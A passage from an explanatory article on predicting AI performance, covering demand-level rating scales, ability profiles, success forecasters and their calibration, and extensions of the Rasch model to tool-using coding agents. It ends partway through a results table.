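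The rubric doesn't fit the rule very well, since surely more than a quarter of adults can take 20% off $50. Zhou and colleagues call it a rule of thumb and leave calibrating the levels on real people to future work. For now, the levels within a scale are probably in roughly the right order, but a 4 in understanding other minds may not be as demanding as a 4 in mathematics.

### Rating 16,108 questions

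The team took up to 500 questions from each of 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, mostly from papers at 2024 AI conferences. They then removed any of the 21,996 questions that looked faulty, ambiguous or hard to mark. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, applied the 18 rubrics to the remaining 16,108 questions, producing 289,944 ratings.

This selection gives cleaner data but makes the questions less like real use. The team excluded tasks that call for long answers or have several valid ones, so the collection contains nothing like drafting a discharge letter. The team later dropped about 12% of the questions because two AI graders did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered correctly.

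To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 questions, 50 for each scale, with three raters per question. The team measured agreement with r_WG, an index that compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that random ratings would produce. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, and researchers generally treat anything above 0.7 as good. Agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83. They then settled their differences by discussing every question on which their ratings were two or more levels apart and taking a majority vote on the rest. GPT-4o's agreement with the settled ratings averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across the scales.

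These numbers are less impressive than they look, because the usual formula gives 0.83 on a six-level scale even when two raters are exactly one level apart on every question. An average of 0.86 could therefore mean that GPT-4o is off by one level on four questions in five. Rating every question one level too high would do little harm, because the ability estimates would rise by the same amount. Errors that vary from question to question are worse, because they make it harder to tell the level at which a model starts to fail.

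Some disagreements were large. GPT-4o rated a question about the results of fertilisation 4 for knowledge of applied science, while the humans rated it 0. The human ratings are also imperfect. The raters reported tiredness and said some of the hardest questions were beyond their expertise, so the check is weakest for the questions that matter most in assessing advanced systems.

There is better evidence that the ratings don't depend on one particular model. When the team repeated the ratings with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, agreement with the humans averaged 0.83, and with the much smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B it averaged 0.74. The team also checked for circularity, because GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the models tested. If it misrated the difficulty of the questions it got wrong, its own profile would be misleading. The correlation between its rating errors and its failures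 averaged −0.06, which is reassuring, although it ranged from −0.35 to 0.38 on individual scales.

### From ratings to a profile

If a model fails a question that demands level 2 quantitative reasoning and level 5 knowledge of chemistry, researchers learn very little about its quantitative reasoning. Ideally, they would estimate each ability from questions that demand no other, but such questions hardly exist. Testing every combination of levels isn't feasible either, because 19 dimensions with six levels each give about 600 trillion combinations.

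Zhou and colleagues use a compromise they call the dominant slice. A question counts towards an ability only if none of its other demands is higher. For quantitative reasoning, the procedure is:

1. Take the questions with a quantitative demand of 1 and no other demand above 1, and calculate the share the model gets right.
2. Do the same for levels 2, 3, 4 and 5, each time leaving out questions with a higher demand on any other scale.
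3. Fit a falling logistic curve to the five success rates: P(success at level l) = σ(k × (a − l)), where σ is the same function as in the Rasch model and k sets how steeply the curve falls.
4. Read off a, the level at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the ability score.

(Strictly, the team uses the area under the curve, which is almost the same number if the model is reliable on easy questions.)

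For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, 3,785 questions qualified for the natural-science slice. The model answered 62% of them correctly and had an ability score of 4.3. The team points out that adding 500 copies of each level 5 question would lower its average to below 40% but leave its ability score at 4.3, because its success rate at each level would not change. The main advantage of an ability score over a benchmark average is that it doesn't depend on how many questions the benchmark has at each level.

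A model with an ability of 4.3 succeeds only a little more than half the time at level 4, so it isn't reliable there. The slope of the curve also matters for safety, because a safety margin measured in levels means little without it. With a slope of k = 1, a system two levels short of a task would still succeed on 12% of attempts, and it would have to be 4.6 levels short before its success rate fell to 1%. Zhou and colleagues found steep curves for attention and for knowing the limits of one's knowledge, but a much flatter one for knowledge of social science.

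High scores also depend partly on an assumption. The best models still succeed quite often at level 5, the top of the scale, so the team has to extend the models' curves beyond the data. It does this by assuming a success rate of zero at level 20 and giving that assumed point a large weight in the fit. A score of 6 or 7 is therefore good evidence that a model is beyond the top of the scale, but weak evidence of how far beyond.

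The team profiled 15 models, the newest from around the start of 2025. How much a model knew depended mostly on its size. Models trained to write out long chains of reasoning did better at logical and quantitative reasoning and at picking out relevant information, as one would expect. They also did better at understanding other minds, even when the models were small. In both model families where the team compared sizes, the largest model was little better than the second-largest.

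### One model on four benchmarks

The paper's main example is DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a fairly small model that learned from the outputs of a much larger one. It has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning (the abstraction scale). Its accuracy on four benchmarks that are supposed to test reasoning runs from 90.5% to 13.3%:

| Benchmark | What it demands | Accuracy |
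|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school arithmetic in words | Typically 2 for quantitative, 1 for logical and 0 for inductive reasoning | 90.5% |
| OlymMATH Easy, olympiad mathematics | Mostly 3 for quantitative and logical reasoning, with some 4s | 61.8% |
| GPQA, advanced science questions | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much more knowledge of natural and applied science | 59.1% |
| OlymMATH Hard, olympiad mathematics | Around 4 for all three kinds of reasoning, with a few 5s | 13.3% |

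The profile suggests that the model's abilities are far above what GSM8K demands and close to what OlymMATH Hard demands. This is a simpler explanation than someone might reach from the accuracies alone, concluding from GSM8K that the model can reason and from OlymMATH Hard that it can't. The profile also explains why the model does slightly worse on GPQA than on OlymMATH Easy, even though GPQA requires less reasoning.

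A profile can also help predict how a change in ability would affect a model's score. If the model's quantitative ability fell from 4.5 to 3, it would still be a level above a typical GSM8K problem, so the model's score on that benchmark should barely change. If it fell to 1, it would be a level below, and the score should drop sharply.

The profile is less successful at explaining why the model solved only 13.3% of OlymMATH Hard. All three of the model's reasoning abilities are above 4, so it correctly answers more than half of the ADeLe questions that reach level 4 on one of those scales and no higher on any other. OlymMATH Hard is probably harder for it because the problems reach level 4 on several scales at once, including mathematical knowledge. If three demands each gave the model a 55% chance of success, and those chances were independent, it would solve only 17% of the problems. A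 forecast therefore needs both the gaps between abilities and demands and a rule for combining them.

### What the benchmarks turned out to measure

The same ratings show what a benchmark tests. Zhou and colleagues argue that a good test of an ability should contain a wide range of demands on that ability, which they define as an average level of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. It should also demand little else, with an average level below 2 on every unrelated scale. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions.

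MedCalcBench, for example, is meant to test medical calculation, but its questions varied mainly in how much information a model had to search through. TimeQA and TempReason are meant to test reasoning about the order of events, but their questions varied in how much everyday knowledge they required. The questions in a civil service exam presented as a test of logical reasoning varied in how much knowledge of applied and social science they required.

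The conditions are strict and the cut-offs are a matter of judgement, so a score of none out of 20 is less bad than it sounds, and the specific mismatches are more useful than the total. OmniMath, a collection of olympiad problems, does not count as a test of quantitative reasoning, presumably because nearly all its problems are hard and their levels vary too little. Few written tests could avoid requiring a fair amount of comprehension.

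Shared scales help settle a dispute about whether language models can reason. Researchers have cited high scores on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, as evidence that they can, and low scores on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad as evidence that they can't. Zhou and colleagues rate most MATH500 problems at levels 2 to 3 for reasoning and the olympiad problems at levels 4 to 5. A model with a reasoning ability of 3.5 would do well on MATH500 and badly on the olympiad.

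Safety testers could make a similar mistake with proxy tasks, the safe exercises that stand in for real attacks. If a model fails one mainly because the instructions are long and full of irrelevant detail, the failure is weak evidence that it can't carry out the attack, because an attacker can write shorter instructions.

### Why some ability scores go out of date

Researchers had inferred abilities from test results before ADeLe, but their methods generally need results from many systems. They use factor analysis, for instance, to look for a few underlying abilities that explain why some scores rise and fall together. Burnell and colleagues applied it to language models and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić and Gignac found a single general factor. These results came only a few months apart, and Zhou and colleagues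 think they most likely differed because the studies covered different models.

Suppose ten models know different amounts but all fail at any problem with more than a few logical steps. Their logic scores don't vary, so factor analysis finds only a knowledge factor. If two models that can reason at length are then added, a logic factor appears, and the ten old models get a score on it even though they haven't changed. Zhou and colleagues say that reasoning scales were probably much less useful for distinguishing models before reasoning models became common in 2025. They include scales that don't yet separate existing models so that a new ability can show up in the profile when it emerges.

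Item response theory has a related problem. It estimates question difficulty and system ability from the same table of results, so both can change when the systems in the table change. Statisticians can connect an old scale to a new one through questions that appear in both, but they have to repeat this as models improve. A variant called the linear logistic test model is closer to ADeLe because it calculates a question's difficulty from its rated demands, so it can handle questions that no system has attempted. But it gives each system only one ability, and it still uses results from all the tested systems to estimate how much each demand matters.

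ADeLe fixes its scales in advance and profiles each model from that model's results alone. Profiling a model this way takes far more answers than a person could give in one sitting, but 16,000 answers are easy to collect from a language model. ADeLe's levels still refer to a population, but one of people, which changes much more slowly than the population of AI models.

The scores still depend partly on the test. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a dominant slice depends on which demands occur together in the collection. If most questions at level 4 for logic also demanded level 4 mathematics, a model weak in mathematics would get a low score for logic.

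Bayesian measurement layouts, described in *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), deal with overlapping demands more directly. The researcher rates the demands of each task and specifies how abilities and demands combine to produce success, including whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. An algorithm then infers which ability levels could plausibly have produced a system's results, and uses them to predict its chance of success on new tasks. It estimates all the abilities together and gives a range for each, which is wide if few tasks demanded that ability. But the estimates depend on the researcher's assumptions about how abilities combine.

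Tešić and colleagues applied the method to a contest in which 23 teams entered AI agents in games designed to test cooperation. The top entries tended to have a higher chance of scoring well when a game required no cooperation, and some lower-scoring entries had stronger cooperative abilities. The contest's organisers reported that the winner used fixed rules written for particular games. The profiles gave a reason to doubt that the winner would cooperate well in a new setting, although anyone going by the contest scores would have expected it to.

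### Matching AI systems to jobs

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026), Prunty, Tešić and colleagues tried to match capability profiles to real jobs. They began with their own list of 18 capabilities, such as planning, working memory and object permanence (keeping track of things out of sight). They had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash rate how much each of about 19,500 benchmark questions demanded each capability. They dropped two capabilities because the raters' scores for them were almost unrelated, and merged the other 16 into eight because questions that demanded one often demanded several others. They then used a measurement layout to profile six models from Google and OpenAI.

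The job survey covered employees in six fields, from warehousing to programming, and 410 of 539 responses passed quality checks. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their work from a list of 18. For each activity, they picked the five capabilities it relied on most and divided 100 points among them. A model's suitability for an activity is the average of the model's capabilities on a logarithmic scale, weighted by those points. If an activity has 60 points for planning and 40 for language, a model with log-capabilities of 2 in planning and 4 in language gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8.

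All six models had similarly shaped profiles, strongest in factual memory, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning and in reasoning about objects and how to use them. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable model for all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash was second every time. The order of the other four models varied slightly, with GPT-4o mini ranking highest among them at building rapport.

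This result is disappointing for capability maps because the two leading models also had the highest average capability. A buyer who wanted the best of the six would have made the same choice from a single overall number, partly because employees in every field gave most of their points to the same few capabilities, including planning, language and memory.

The survey asked how important each capability was but not how much of it the work demanded, which is the information that would have made the map most useful. Planning might get 60 points both for arranging a team lunch and for moving a factory, so planning would add the same amount to a model's score for both. Prunty and colleagues recognise this, and say their scores compare systems but do not give a probability of success. They suggest using the scores to decide what to pilot. They did not check the scores against how well the models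 performed at work.

The researchers also tested the method on 20 simulated agents whose profiles they already knew. It recovered each agent's relative strengths and weaknesses well, with a correlation of 0.92 between true and estimated values. But when the researchers let each agent have its own baseline chance of success, the correlation for overall level was only 0.12, because a capable agent with a low baseline produces the same results as a weaker one with a high baseline. Assuming a common baseline raised it to 0.98. This method can therefore identify a system's relative strengths from its results alone, but estimating its overall level requires comparing it with other systems or assuming something about the baseline. The simulated data also came from the same model that the researchers used to analyse them, so the test could not show that real AI systems fail in the way the model assumes.

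### Where the scales fall short

Overlapping demands matter more for safety than for choosing office software, because a safety case may depend on distinguishing a system that lacks planning ability from one that lacks knowledge. Test results can't support that distinction if nearly every question that demands a lot of planning also demands a lot of knowledge. ADeLe mostly avoids this problem, since only two pairs of its scales correlate above 0.8, and both involve abstraction. But Prunty and colleagues had to halve their number of capabilities by merging them, and planning was combined with others. The remedy is to write questions that demand much of one ability and little of the others, which Zhou and colleagues also recommend.

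The scales also don't extend far enough to describe the most capable systems well. Zhou and colleagues say their collection has very few good questions at level 5 or above, and no question in the workplace study reached level 5 on any of the eight merged capabilities. By ADeLe's rule of thumb, level 5+ covers everything from tasks that one person in 10,000 can do to tasks that nobody has ever done. These tasks may differ enormously in how dangerous it would be for an AI system to manage them. Zhou and colleagues plan to add higher levels without changing the existing ones, but someone will have to write and rate the new questions, and neither GPT-4o nor five researchers would be very reliable at judging them.

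Both studies tested models on text and without tools, so their profiles may underestimate what a deployed agent can do. Prunty and colleagues give the example of a program that makes up for a model's poor object permanence by tracking background changes.

The hardest problem to fix may be that the categories and levels come from human psychology. A task is at a low level if most people can do it, but this is a weaker guide to what an AI system with uneven abilities can do. AI systems may also do tasks differently from people. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely heavily on planning but an AI system may do well by matching patterns it has seen before. A rating of how much planning the work requires would then be a poor guide to whether the system can do it.

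If a scale describes what makes tasks hard for AI systems, success should fall as the level rises. Zhou and colleagues checked this on the questions where each demand was dominant, and found a correlation between level and success stronger than −0.25 on most of the 18 scales. The ratings also help to predict success on unfamiliar benchmarks, which would be surprising if human difficulty were irrelevant to models. However, success did not fall as the demand for spatial reasoning rose. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to having too few questions that demand much spatial reasoning. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if people and language models found different spatial problems hard, and we would need more questions to tell which explanation is correct.

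## From a capability profile to a forecast for a single task

A capability profile and a task's demand levels give 18 gaps between what a model can do and what the task requires, but someone deciding whether to use the model needs a single probability. Zhou and colleagues tried two ways of getting one, a fixed formula and a predictor that learns from the model's past results.

The formula turns each gap into a probability, p = σ(ability − demand), as in the Rasch model. It treats the chance of guessing correctly as a nineteenth probability and averages all 19:

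S = [(p₁^r + p₂^r + … + p₁₉^r) / 19]^(1/r)

With r = 1 this is the ordinary mean, so a surplus in one ability can make up for a shortfall in another. As r approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which a single low probability pulls down much further. The team tried three values of r, and 0.25 ranked tasks best. Its AUROC averaged 0.76 across 15 models, so profiles contain usable information about individual tasks.

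The probabilities were less reliable, for a reason that a hypothetical example shows. A model exceeds a task's demands by three levels on 17 scales and falls three levels short on the last. Each surplus gives a 95% chance of success, and the shortfall gives 5%. Ignoring guessing, the formula with r = 0.25 forecasts an 85% chance of success overall, because one low number among 18 barely changes the average. If the task required all 18 abilities and the chances were independent, the right forecast would be their product, about 2%. The true chance is presumably somewhere between the two and depends on which ability is lacking, which a fixed formula can't learn.

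### Training an assessor

An assessor can learn from a model's record how the demands of a question relate to the model's chance of success. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate assessor for each of their 15 models. The input for each question is 19 numbers: the 18 demand levels, which GPT-4o assigned from the question's text, and unguessability. The training data also includes whether the model succeeded on each question. After training, the assessor estimates the probability of success from the 19 numbers alone.

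The method is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts questions into groups using yes-or-no tests. For example, a question might have a logical demand above 3 and a demand for mathematical knowledge of 2 or less, which puts it in a group with 80 earlier questions. If the model got 52 of those right, the tree's forecast is 65%. The forest averages the forecasts of all its trees. Unlike the formula, a tree can account for combinations, such as length mattering only when a question also requires a lot of logic.

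This assessor infers the model's strengths from the raw results instead of using the capability profile, so its accuracy is evidence for the demand scales but only indirect evidence for the profiles built on them.

The team compared the demand-based assessor with two assessors that work from the text of the question. One averages the embeddings of the question's words, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together, and feeds the result to a random forest. The other is the small LLaMA-3.1-8B, which the team fine-tuned to predict success from the question. Training and testing the demand-based assessor for one model took about 4 seconds on a laptop processor, while the fine-tuned LLaMA took about 300 hours on a graphics processor. The 4 seconds don't include GPT-4o's ratings, but the team had to collect those only once for all 15 models.

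### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

The team divided the questions into ten parts, trained on nine and forecast the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been forecast. It divided the questions at random in the easiest version, and kept whole tasks or whole benchmarks out of the training data in the harder ones.

The averages in the table come from the 2025 preprint by Zhou and colleagues and give more weight to the more accurate models. The number in brackets is the expected calibration error. Zhou and colleagues calculated it by sorting the forecasts into ten bands, measuring the gap between the average forecast and the actual success rate in each band, and averaging the gaps, with each band weighted by its number of questions.

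| Questions to forecast | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| Held-out tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| Held-out benchmarks | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

Forecasts from the demand levels rank familiar questions no better than the fine-tuned LLaMA's do. They outperform LLaMA's as the questions become less familiar, with a larger advantage in calibration than in ranking. On new benchmarks, forecasts from the demand levels were off by about 4 percentage points, and LLaMA's by about 12.

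The embeddings did worse than guessing for the more capable models, with an AUROC of 0.39 for Llama-3.1-405B. Zhou and colleagues think the text-based assessors had learned spurious features. For instance, if the chemistry questions in the training data were easy, an assessor might learn to predict success whenever a question contains chemical terms, and so be badly wrong on a benchmark of hard chemistry problems.

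An AUROC of 0.75 means that the assessor ranks a random success above a random failure three times in four. If the scores of successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width, someone who wants to avoid 80% of the failures would have to refuse 46% of the tasks the model would have done correctly. That share is 29% at an AUROC of 0.84 and 54% at 0.70.

In the preprint's results for individual models, the assessor's AUROC on held-out benchmarks was 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.82 for Llama-3.1-405B, but between 0.68 and 0.73 for the six reasoning models. For o1, OpenAI's reasoning model and the most accurate of the 15 models, the AUROC was 0.710 using demand levels and 0.704 using the fine-tuned LLaMA, so demand levels had almost no advantage in ranking. Since reasoning models are now standard, this method would probably achieve an AUROC closer to 0.70 than to 0.75 on new benchmarks.

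Zhou and colleagues give two reasons why forecasts are less accurate on new benchmarks. First, the 20 benchmarks cover only some combinations of demands, so a new benchmark may require forecasts for combinations that were rare in the assessor's training data. They suggest that better coverage could restore accuracy to the in-distribution level, which is plausible but untested. Second, the collection has too few very hard questions.

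That shortage can't explain much of the difference between the two kinds of model, because GPT-4o and the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model answered almost the same share of questions correctly, 71% and 70%. Yet GPT-4o's AUROC fell by 0.06 between familiar questions and new benchmarks, while the DeepSeek model's fell by 0.14. Reasoning models' patterns of failure seem to carry over less well from one benchmark to another.

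### How much detail the forecast needs

If the advantage comes from having a detailed map, removing detail should make the forecasts worse. Zhou and colleagues retrained the assessor on various subsets of the ratings, and also on a single number: GPT-4o's answer when asked how difficult a question is from 1 to 5. These are the average AUROCs:

| Input to the assessor | In-distribution | Held-out benchmarks |
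|---|---|---|
| All 19 dimensions | 0.839 | 0.747 |
| 11 broader dimensions | 0.825 | 0.745 |
| The six most informative dimensions | 0.811 | 0.742 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 | 0.731 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.644 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.699 |

(The supplement's captions for the difficulty rating appear to swap held-out tasks and held-out benchmarks. The figure here is the one that the supplement compares with ADeLe's 0.747.)

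On new benchmarks, using six dimensions gives almost as good a ranking as using all 19. The six are knowing the limits of one's knowledge, unguessability, knowledge of formal science, abstraction, logical reasoning and picking out relevant information. The team chose them for their contribution on this same collection of questions, which slightly inflates their result, and the most useful dimensions differ between model families. This is a reason to keep the full set for unfamiliar tasks, even though most of it adds little here.

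A single difficulty rating per question comes closer to matching the detailed map than either text-based assessor does. It scores 0.70 on new benchmarks, slightly above the fine-tuned LLaMA. For the two largest DeepSeek reasoning models, it ranks questions slightly better than the map with all 19 dimensions, by about 0.01. The map is clearly better calibrated, with an average error of 0.04 against 0.09. So most of the ability to rank unfamiliar questions seems to come from knowing how hard each one is overall, and the map improves the ranking modestly and the probabilities more.

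Two further tests help to show where the improvement comes from. GPT-4o is far larger than the LLaMA model in the comparison, so the demand levels might have given better predictions only because a better model rated them. The team therefore had the same small LLaMA model rate the demands. The AUROC on new benchmarks fell to 0.714, still above the 0.692 that the model achieved when fine-tuned on the text, which suggests that the rubrics themselves help. The team also replaced the random forest with logistic regression, which adds up the demands with a weight for each. The average on new benchmarks fell to 0.710, and the figure for o1 to 0.607, so the result also depends on a method that can handle combinations of demands.

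### Why no forecast is perfect

Some failures would remain unpredictable even with ideal ratings. On a test of 200 four-option questions, a model that knows 100 answers and guesses the rest would get about 25 of the guesses right and 75 wrong. A forecaster who knows which questions the model will guess on still can't tell which guesses will be right, and so reaches an AUROC of only 0.9.

Zhou and colleagues discuss several such sources of noise. Models may have memorised some answers. Many models give different answers on different runs, and two phrasings of a question can produce different answers even though GPT-4o would assign both phrasings the same demand levels. Zhou and colleagues think guessing and memorisation matter a great deal, because atypicality, volume and unguessability alone predict success fairly well on familiar questions.

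Errors by the raters and graders add more noise, though a manual check of 100 gradings found 98 correct. The team argues that its results therefore understate what the method could do, and that better raters and graders will improve it. This is a reasonable claim about the scales, but a company using a model also has to deal with the model's randomness and sensitivity to phrasing, and will often be less sure what counts as success.

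### Deciding whether to accept a task

A forecast is useful if it changes what someone does. The simplest use is a rule that gives a task to the model only if its predicted chance of success is above some threshold, and otherwise refuses it or passes it to a person. If a success is worth b and a failure costs c, accepting a task pays when

P(success) > c / (b + c).

For a failure that costs three times what a success is worth, the threshold is 3/4, or 75%.

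The following numbers are invented. An assessor forecasts 1,000 tasks:

- 400 tasks with a 90% chance of success, of which the model would fail 40.
- 300 tasks with a 70% chance, of which it would fail 90.
- 200 tasks with a 50% chance, of which it would fail 100.
- 100 tasks with a 30% chance, of which it would fail 70.

The forecasts are perfectly calibrated and their AUROC is 0.76, close to ADeLe's result on new benchmarks. Here is how the 75% rule works out, counting each success as +1 and each failure as −3:

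| | Tasks accepted | Failures that slip through | Good uses refused | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1,000 | 300 | 0 | −200 |
| Calibrated forecasts | 400 | 40 | 340 | +240 |
| Forecasts 6 points too high | 700 | 130 | 130 | +180 |
| Forecasts 16 points too low | 0 | 0 | 700 | 0 |

The rule prevents 260 of the 300 failures, but it also means refusing almost half of the tasks the model would have done correctly. It is still worth using, given the values assigned to success and failure, because someone who knew only the average would forecast 70% for every task and refuse them all, for a net value of zero.

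Calibration errors move tasks across the threshold. If every forecast is 6 points too high, which is about GPT-4o's average calibration error on held-out benchmarks, the 70% group gets a forecast of 76% and the rule accepts it. The number of failures accepted more than triples, while the number of good uses refused drops from 340 to 130. If every forecast is 16 points too low, the rule refuses everything. These changes are sudden because the example gives hundreds of tasks the same forecast. If forecasts were spread evenly, the damage would grow gradually and depend on how many tasks were near the threshold.

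Small calibration errors matter much more when failures are very harmful. If a failure does 1,000 times as much harm as a success does good, the threshold is about 99.9%. If a forecast of 99.9% is one percentage point too high, the true failure rate is 1.1%, eleven times the forecast rate. Even ADeLe's in-distribution calibration error of 0.01 is too large for such a decision.

### Forecasting after the answer

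The rule can also run after a model has answered, to check the answer before passing it on. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained predictors to judge whether an answer is correct, given the question, the answer and the name of the model that produced it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on the graded answers of eight language models. Most of the questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, or TriviaQA, a trivia quiz.

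The first experiment tested whether a model has special knowledge of its own reliability. When the predictors saw only the question, Llama3-70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B, another company's model, did so with 78.2%. That comparison is weak evidence, because Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly and a predictor that always expected success would have done about as well. The results are more convincing when the predictors also saw Llama's answers. Qwen then predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the correct answers. Outsiders may therefore be able to forecast a model's success without relying on its stated confidence.

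The general predictor also worked for models whose results were not in its training data. For Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own results. It transferred less well to a new dataset. A general predictor trained on MMLU ranked TriviaQA answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of about 0.90 for both, but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023. Recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 graded answers, reduced the error to 0.031.

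Xiao and colleagues also tested the choice between answering and abstaining, using Llama3-70B's answers. With errors limited to 5% of accepted answers, the system could answer 30.0% more questions using the general predictor than using Llama's own confidence, and 10.8% more than using a predictor trained only on Llama's results.

These AUROCs are higher than ADeLe's, but these predictors saw the model's answers, and checking an answer is often easier than predicting whether it will be right. When Xiao and colleagues removed the answers, accuracy fell substantially. Predictors that need to see the answer also can't warn of harm that happens while the model is still working. If a predictor still ranks cases well in a new setting, a few hundred graded cases from that setting can recalibrate its probabilities. A hospital could do this with its own records before relying on a 75% threshold.

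### How well people predict success

The realistic alternative to an assessor is often human judgement, but people seem to predict AI performance poorly. Among the studies Zhou and colleagues summarise, Carlini found that people were only marginally better than chance at predicting whether GPT-4 would succeed at a task. Vafa and colleagues found that people who had seen some of a model's answers later expected too much of it, particularly with larger models and high stakes. Another study found that people's predictions became less reliable as systems became more capable. Explanations from the model may not help. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident whether or not the answer was right.

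These studies suggest that a modest assessor could improve on unaided intuition, but they used their own questions and models, so they don't provide a human AUROC to compare with 0.75. Zhou and colleagues hope that people will predict better if they can see a capability profile. Testing this would require a separate experiment, giving people profiles and scoring their forecasts.

### How general the result is

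Zhou and colleagues describe their forecasts as robust on new tasks and benchmarks. The evidence supports this for questions that resemble the ones they collected, but a "new" benchmark in their tests can be similar to those used in training. The 20 benchmarks come from nine papers, and three of the benchmarks, MenatQA, TempReason and TimeQA, are all meant to test reasoning about the order of events. Holding out one of these can leave the other two in the training data.

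The benchmarks also differ widely in difficulty. GPT-4o correctly answered 98.9% of the Date Arithmetic questions but only 27.2% of the questions in ChemLLMBench, a chemistry benchmark. Part of the assessor's AUROC may therefore come from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones, which doesn't help a company with only one kind of task.

Every assessor in the study also needs a record of past results from the model it predicts. Even the team's "universal" assessor, which covers all 15 models at once, identifies each model by a label, so it has no information about a sixteenth. Collecting a record is manageable, since a reduced set of 6,179 questions gives nearly the same capability profiles as the full 16,108. *Scales++* (2025) reduces testing further by using 16 of the ADeLe dimensions to choose small subsets of benchmarks. This suggests that other work can use the scales, though choosing test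 questions differs from forecasting success on a new kind of task.

A harder problem is that an assessor needs examples of a model's failures to learn where it fails, and better models provide fewer of them. The most accurate model in the study, o1, dates from December 2024 and answered 84% of the questions correctly. A much stronger model might get so few wrong that the assessor would learn mostly about faulty questions and grading errors. The harder questions that Zhou and colleagues plan to add are therefore necessary for forecasting as well as for measuring ability.

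These tests differ most from deployment in their tasks, which are all English text questions that a grader can mark right or wrong. Zhou and colleagues reply that the hard-to-grade questions they left out aren't necessarily easier or harder for a model. That may be true, but it doesn't show that demand levels predict success on those questions equally well. They encourage others to extend the scales to images, robots and agents, and acknowledge that open-ended tasks may need better automatic grading before anyone can train or test an assessor on them.

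## Predicting agents that use tools

An agent that fixes software is harder to forecast than a model that answers a question, because more things can affect the outcome. Suppose a company gives an agent a bug report and a copy of the program's code. The agent searches the files, edits some of them, runs the program and reads the errors, perhaps for hundreds of steps. It may fail because the model misunderstands the bug, but also because the scaffold cuts off long error messages, the machine lacks a package the program needs, or a hidden test checks something the bug report never mentioned. According to a textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab, performance on agent benchmarks depends on the scaffold as much as the model.

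Long tasks also magnify small forecasting errors. Over 50 independent steps, an agent with 99% reliability per step has a 61% chance of finishing, and one with 98% has a 36% chance. Real agents notice and undo some of their mistakes, so a forecaster has to know how well they recover as well as how often they make mistakes.

### A formula for the model, the scaffold and the task

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, extend the Rasch model to coding agents by splitting ability into two parts:

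P(success) = σ(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)

They fit this to public results from four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bug reports from Python projects, and SWE-bench Pro is a harder version with more varied projects. Terminal-Bench 2.0 covers work at the command line. GSO tests whether agents can make programs faster, and an agent passes only if its version runs at least 95% as fast as an expert's. Few agents appear on more than one of these leaderboards, but many models and scaffolds do, so splitting an agent's ability between its model and its scaffold lets the researchers put all four benchmarks on one scale.

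To forecast a task that no agent has tried, they need its difficulty, which they predict in three steps:

1. Fit the formula to past results. This gives an ability for each model and scaffold, and a difficulty for each task.
2. Describe each task by 15 ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 supplies 12 of them from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution (the correct answer that the benchmark's designers hold). They include how much specialised knowledge the task needs and how hard the cause of the bug will be to find. GPT-5.4 explores the repository, the project's collection of code, and supplies the other three, such as the size of the codebase.
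3. Use ridge regression to find the weights that best turn the ratings into the difficulties from step 1. Ridge regression is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large weights, which makes it less likely to fit accidents in a small dataset. The same weights then give a difficulty for any new task.

A better scaffold helps most on tasks near the limit of what the agent can do, which are also the tasks that matter for a safety margin. In the published estimates, Claude Opus 4.6 has an ability of 3.332 and the Terminus 2 scaffold has −0.490, for a total of 2.842. The average GSO task has a difficulty of 2.907, so the gap is −0.065 and the chance of success is 48%. The average SWE-bench Pro task has a difficulty of 0.407, so the gap is 2.435 and the chance is 92%. Replacing Terminus 2 with a better scaffold, Terminus KIRA (0.729), raises the chance to 76% on the GSO task but only to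 97% on the SWE-bench Pro task.

There is little evidence that adding the model's and scaffold's abilities predicts performance better than combining them in other ways. When Ge and colleagues compared rules on SWE-bench Verified, the sum gave an AUROC of 0.939, and using only the larger or only the smaller of the two abilities gave 0.937. The scores are nearly equal even though the rules make very different predictions for a weak model with an excellent scaffold. Ge and colleagues also caution that models and scaffolds may stop being independent as developers train them together.

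### Results, from familiar to unfamiliar

The table gives AUROCs for three kinds of forecast. The upper bound comes from a model fitted to all the results, including the ones it predicts, so no real forecaster could expect to reach it.

| What is new | Benchmark | Simple average | Best forecast | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pairing of a known model and a known scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
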